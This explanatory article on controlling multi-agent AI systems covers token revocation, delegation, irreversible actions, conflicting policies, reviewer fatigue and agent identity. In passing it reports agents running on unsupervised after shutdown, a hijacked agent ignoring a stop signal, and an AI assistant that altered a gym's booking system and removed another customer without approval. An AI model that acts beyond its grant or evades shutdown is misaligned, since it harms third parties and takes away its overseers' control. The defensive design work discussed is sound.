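Short token lifetimes avoid the need to contact every service when authority is withdrawn, but an agent with a ten-minute token can keep using that authority for up to ten minutes. One-minute tokens reduce the delay but need ten times as many renewals, and a broker outage would stop every agent within a minute. A company could use ten-minute tokens for routine reading and require a live check before each payment, although the check can't recall a payment that the service has already sent.

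Revocation also has to reach any agents that the first agent started. If each agent can start three others, four levels of delegation produce

$$3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120$$

additional agents. Reid and colleagues warn that these may continue unsupervised after someone stops the orchestrator. They recommend that an orchestrator pass on the shutdown signal, and that agents have time limits in case the signal doesn't arrive. They also suggest caps on the number of agents and the resources they use.

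A hijacked agent could ignore the signal. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* offers stronger protection, because revoking a token also invalidates all the tokens derived from it. An agent with an invalid token can't use the protected tools, but it can keep running and using computing power. The platform therefore needs its own way to end the process.

In a survey by the security vendor Kiteworks, cited by Zuplo, 60% of organisations said they couldn't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent. Kiteworks and Zuplo both have a commercial interest in this result.

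### When a refusal leaves work half done

Suppose a manager asks agents to replace a supplier. One agent cancels the old contract, and another tries to sign a new one. The new contract costs more than the manager authorised, so the safety service correctly refuses it, but the company now has no supplier. Revoking authority during the task could have the same effect.

The orchestrator could check the permissions for every planned step before starting. This would catch the problem if the price were known in advance, but agents often decide on later steps only after earlier ones finish. Permissions can also change in the meantime, so an early check doesn't replace the one made when an agent acts.

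Another remedy is to leave irreversible steps until last. The agents could negotiate the new contract, get the price approved and only then cancel the old one. The company may pay two suppliers for a few days, but that is usually better than having no supplier.

For steps that agents can reverse, Reid and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints so that the system can return to an earlier state. But undoing an action also requires permission. If the manager's grant includes "cancel contract" but not "reinstate contract", the agents can't reverse a wrongful cancellation. The company could add the reinstatement permission to the grant, which gives a hijacked agent more to misuse, or give it to a separate recovery program.

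A recent incident shows why developers should check which actions an agent can undo before it acts. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a report of an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. The user had asked for a booking but hadn't approved either action. A grant limited to "reserve a class within the permitted dates" could have blocked both, if the booking system had enforced it.

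A transaction is harder to reverse once another company has acted on it. A seller may have shipped the goods or hired a subcontractor by the time the buyer notices a mistake. Reid and colleagues propose a clearance period before a transaction becomes final, during which either side could cancel. This would delay all transactions, including correct ones, and would be useful only if someone reviewed them during that time.

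### When two owners' policies conflict

If one owner allows an action and another forbids it, the system usually blocks it. This is safe but can make cooperation difficult, because each additional owner may refuse more legitimate requests, just as each additional check may block more of them by mistake.

Intersecting policies can't resolve a conflict in which one policy requires an action that another forbids. For example, a buyer may have to keep its agents' negotiation records for seven years, while a seller requires its partners to delete price lists after 30 days. Once the seller's agent has sent its prices, the buyer must break one of the two rules. Blocking the action afterwards doesn't help, so the companies have to find the conflict before their agents exchange any data.

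Reid and colleagues recommend that companies jointly map the data that will pass between them and compare it with their obligations. In this case, they might agree that the buyer will keep a record of the final price but not the whole list. The agreement should also specify whose interpretation counts in a dispute, since each company may have evidence that its own agent acted correctly.

Some conflicts come from different meanings of the same word. One company may use "delivery" to mean when the goods leave the warehouse, while the other uses it to mean when they arrive. Both agents can then accept the same contract but disagree about whether the seller is late. Shared definitions would help, and Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents write out the terms in a fixed format before committing to a deal. A program can then compare the two versions, and a person can review them.

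All of this takes time, and it works best between companies that expect to deal with each other repeatedly. A company that meets a new supplier through its agent has no existing agreement to rely on, so it may have to refuse the deal or send it to a person.

### When approval requests pile up

Many of these remedies end with a request for human approval. If a company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day, and each task produces two requests that take two minutes each to review, the reviews take about 67 hours a day, or the full-time work of more than eight people. People under this pressure tend to approve requests without reading them properly. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers come to trust automated results too much, tire of repeated decisions and eventually lose the skills they need to find mistakes.

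One recommendation is to let fixed policies decide on low-risk, reversible actions. If these policies handled 95% of 2,000 daily requests, reviewing the other 100 would take a little over three hours a day. But the policies may classify some dangerous actions as low-risk. An attacker could also split one large payment into many small ones, so the company would need a shared spending limit.

Reid and colleagues also want companies to set a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. Each option reduces the savings from using agents. A company can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by adding known mistakes to the queue and measuring how many they catch.

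The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, so that an agent can't classify its own action as harmless. They suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. This would leave people with fewer actions to review, but several agents may make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A company should therefore test whether the group of agents catches known mistakes before relying on it.

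### Agents from other organisations

Within one company, a central broker can issue tokens, revoke them and record every delegation. But another company's agent may present a token from a broker that the first company has no reason to trust. The companies also keep separate logs, so after a failure each may be able to reconstruct only its own part of the chain.

Reid and colleagues recommend that companies with a common agreement also share a system for identifying agents and the people or organisations responsible for them. Each company would sign the record of its own agents' actions and add it to a shared, tamper-evident log. The signature prevents the company from later denying that it gave this account, but doesn't prove that the actions took place.

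Payment companies have begun to build parts of such a system. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases. The merchant and the banks on both sides can tell that an agent made the purchase. For other kinds of work, the identity systems of Microsoft, Amazon and Google may not be compatible, and no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them.

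On the open internet, agents may have no agreement with each other. Technical standards for portable digital identities exist, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted organisation that issues such identities to agents. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. Without such an issuer, one person can easily present many agents as independent parties. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people.

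Revoking a credential is also harder without a central authority, because the issuer cannot reliably notify everyone who might accept it. Current systems instead use credentials that expire quickly, which suit a brief purchase better than an agent that runs for months.

Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. A company can still let such an agent ask about its products or place an order, but it should give the agent no more authority than it gives an anonymous visitor to its website.
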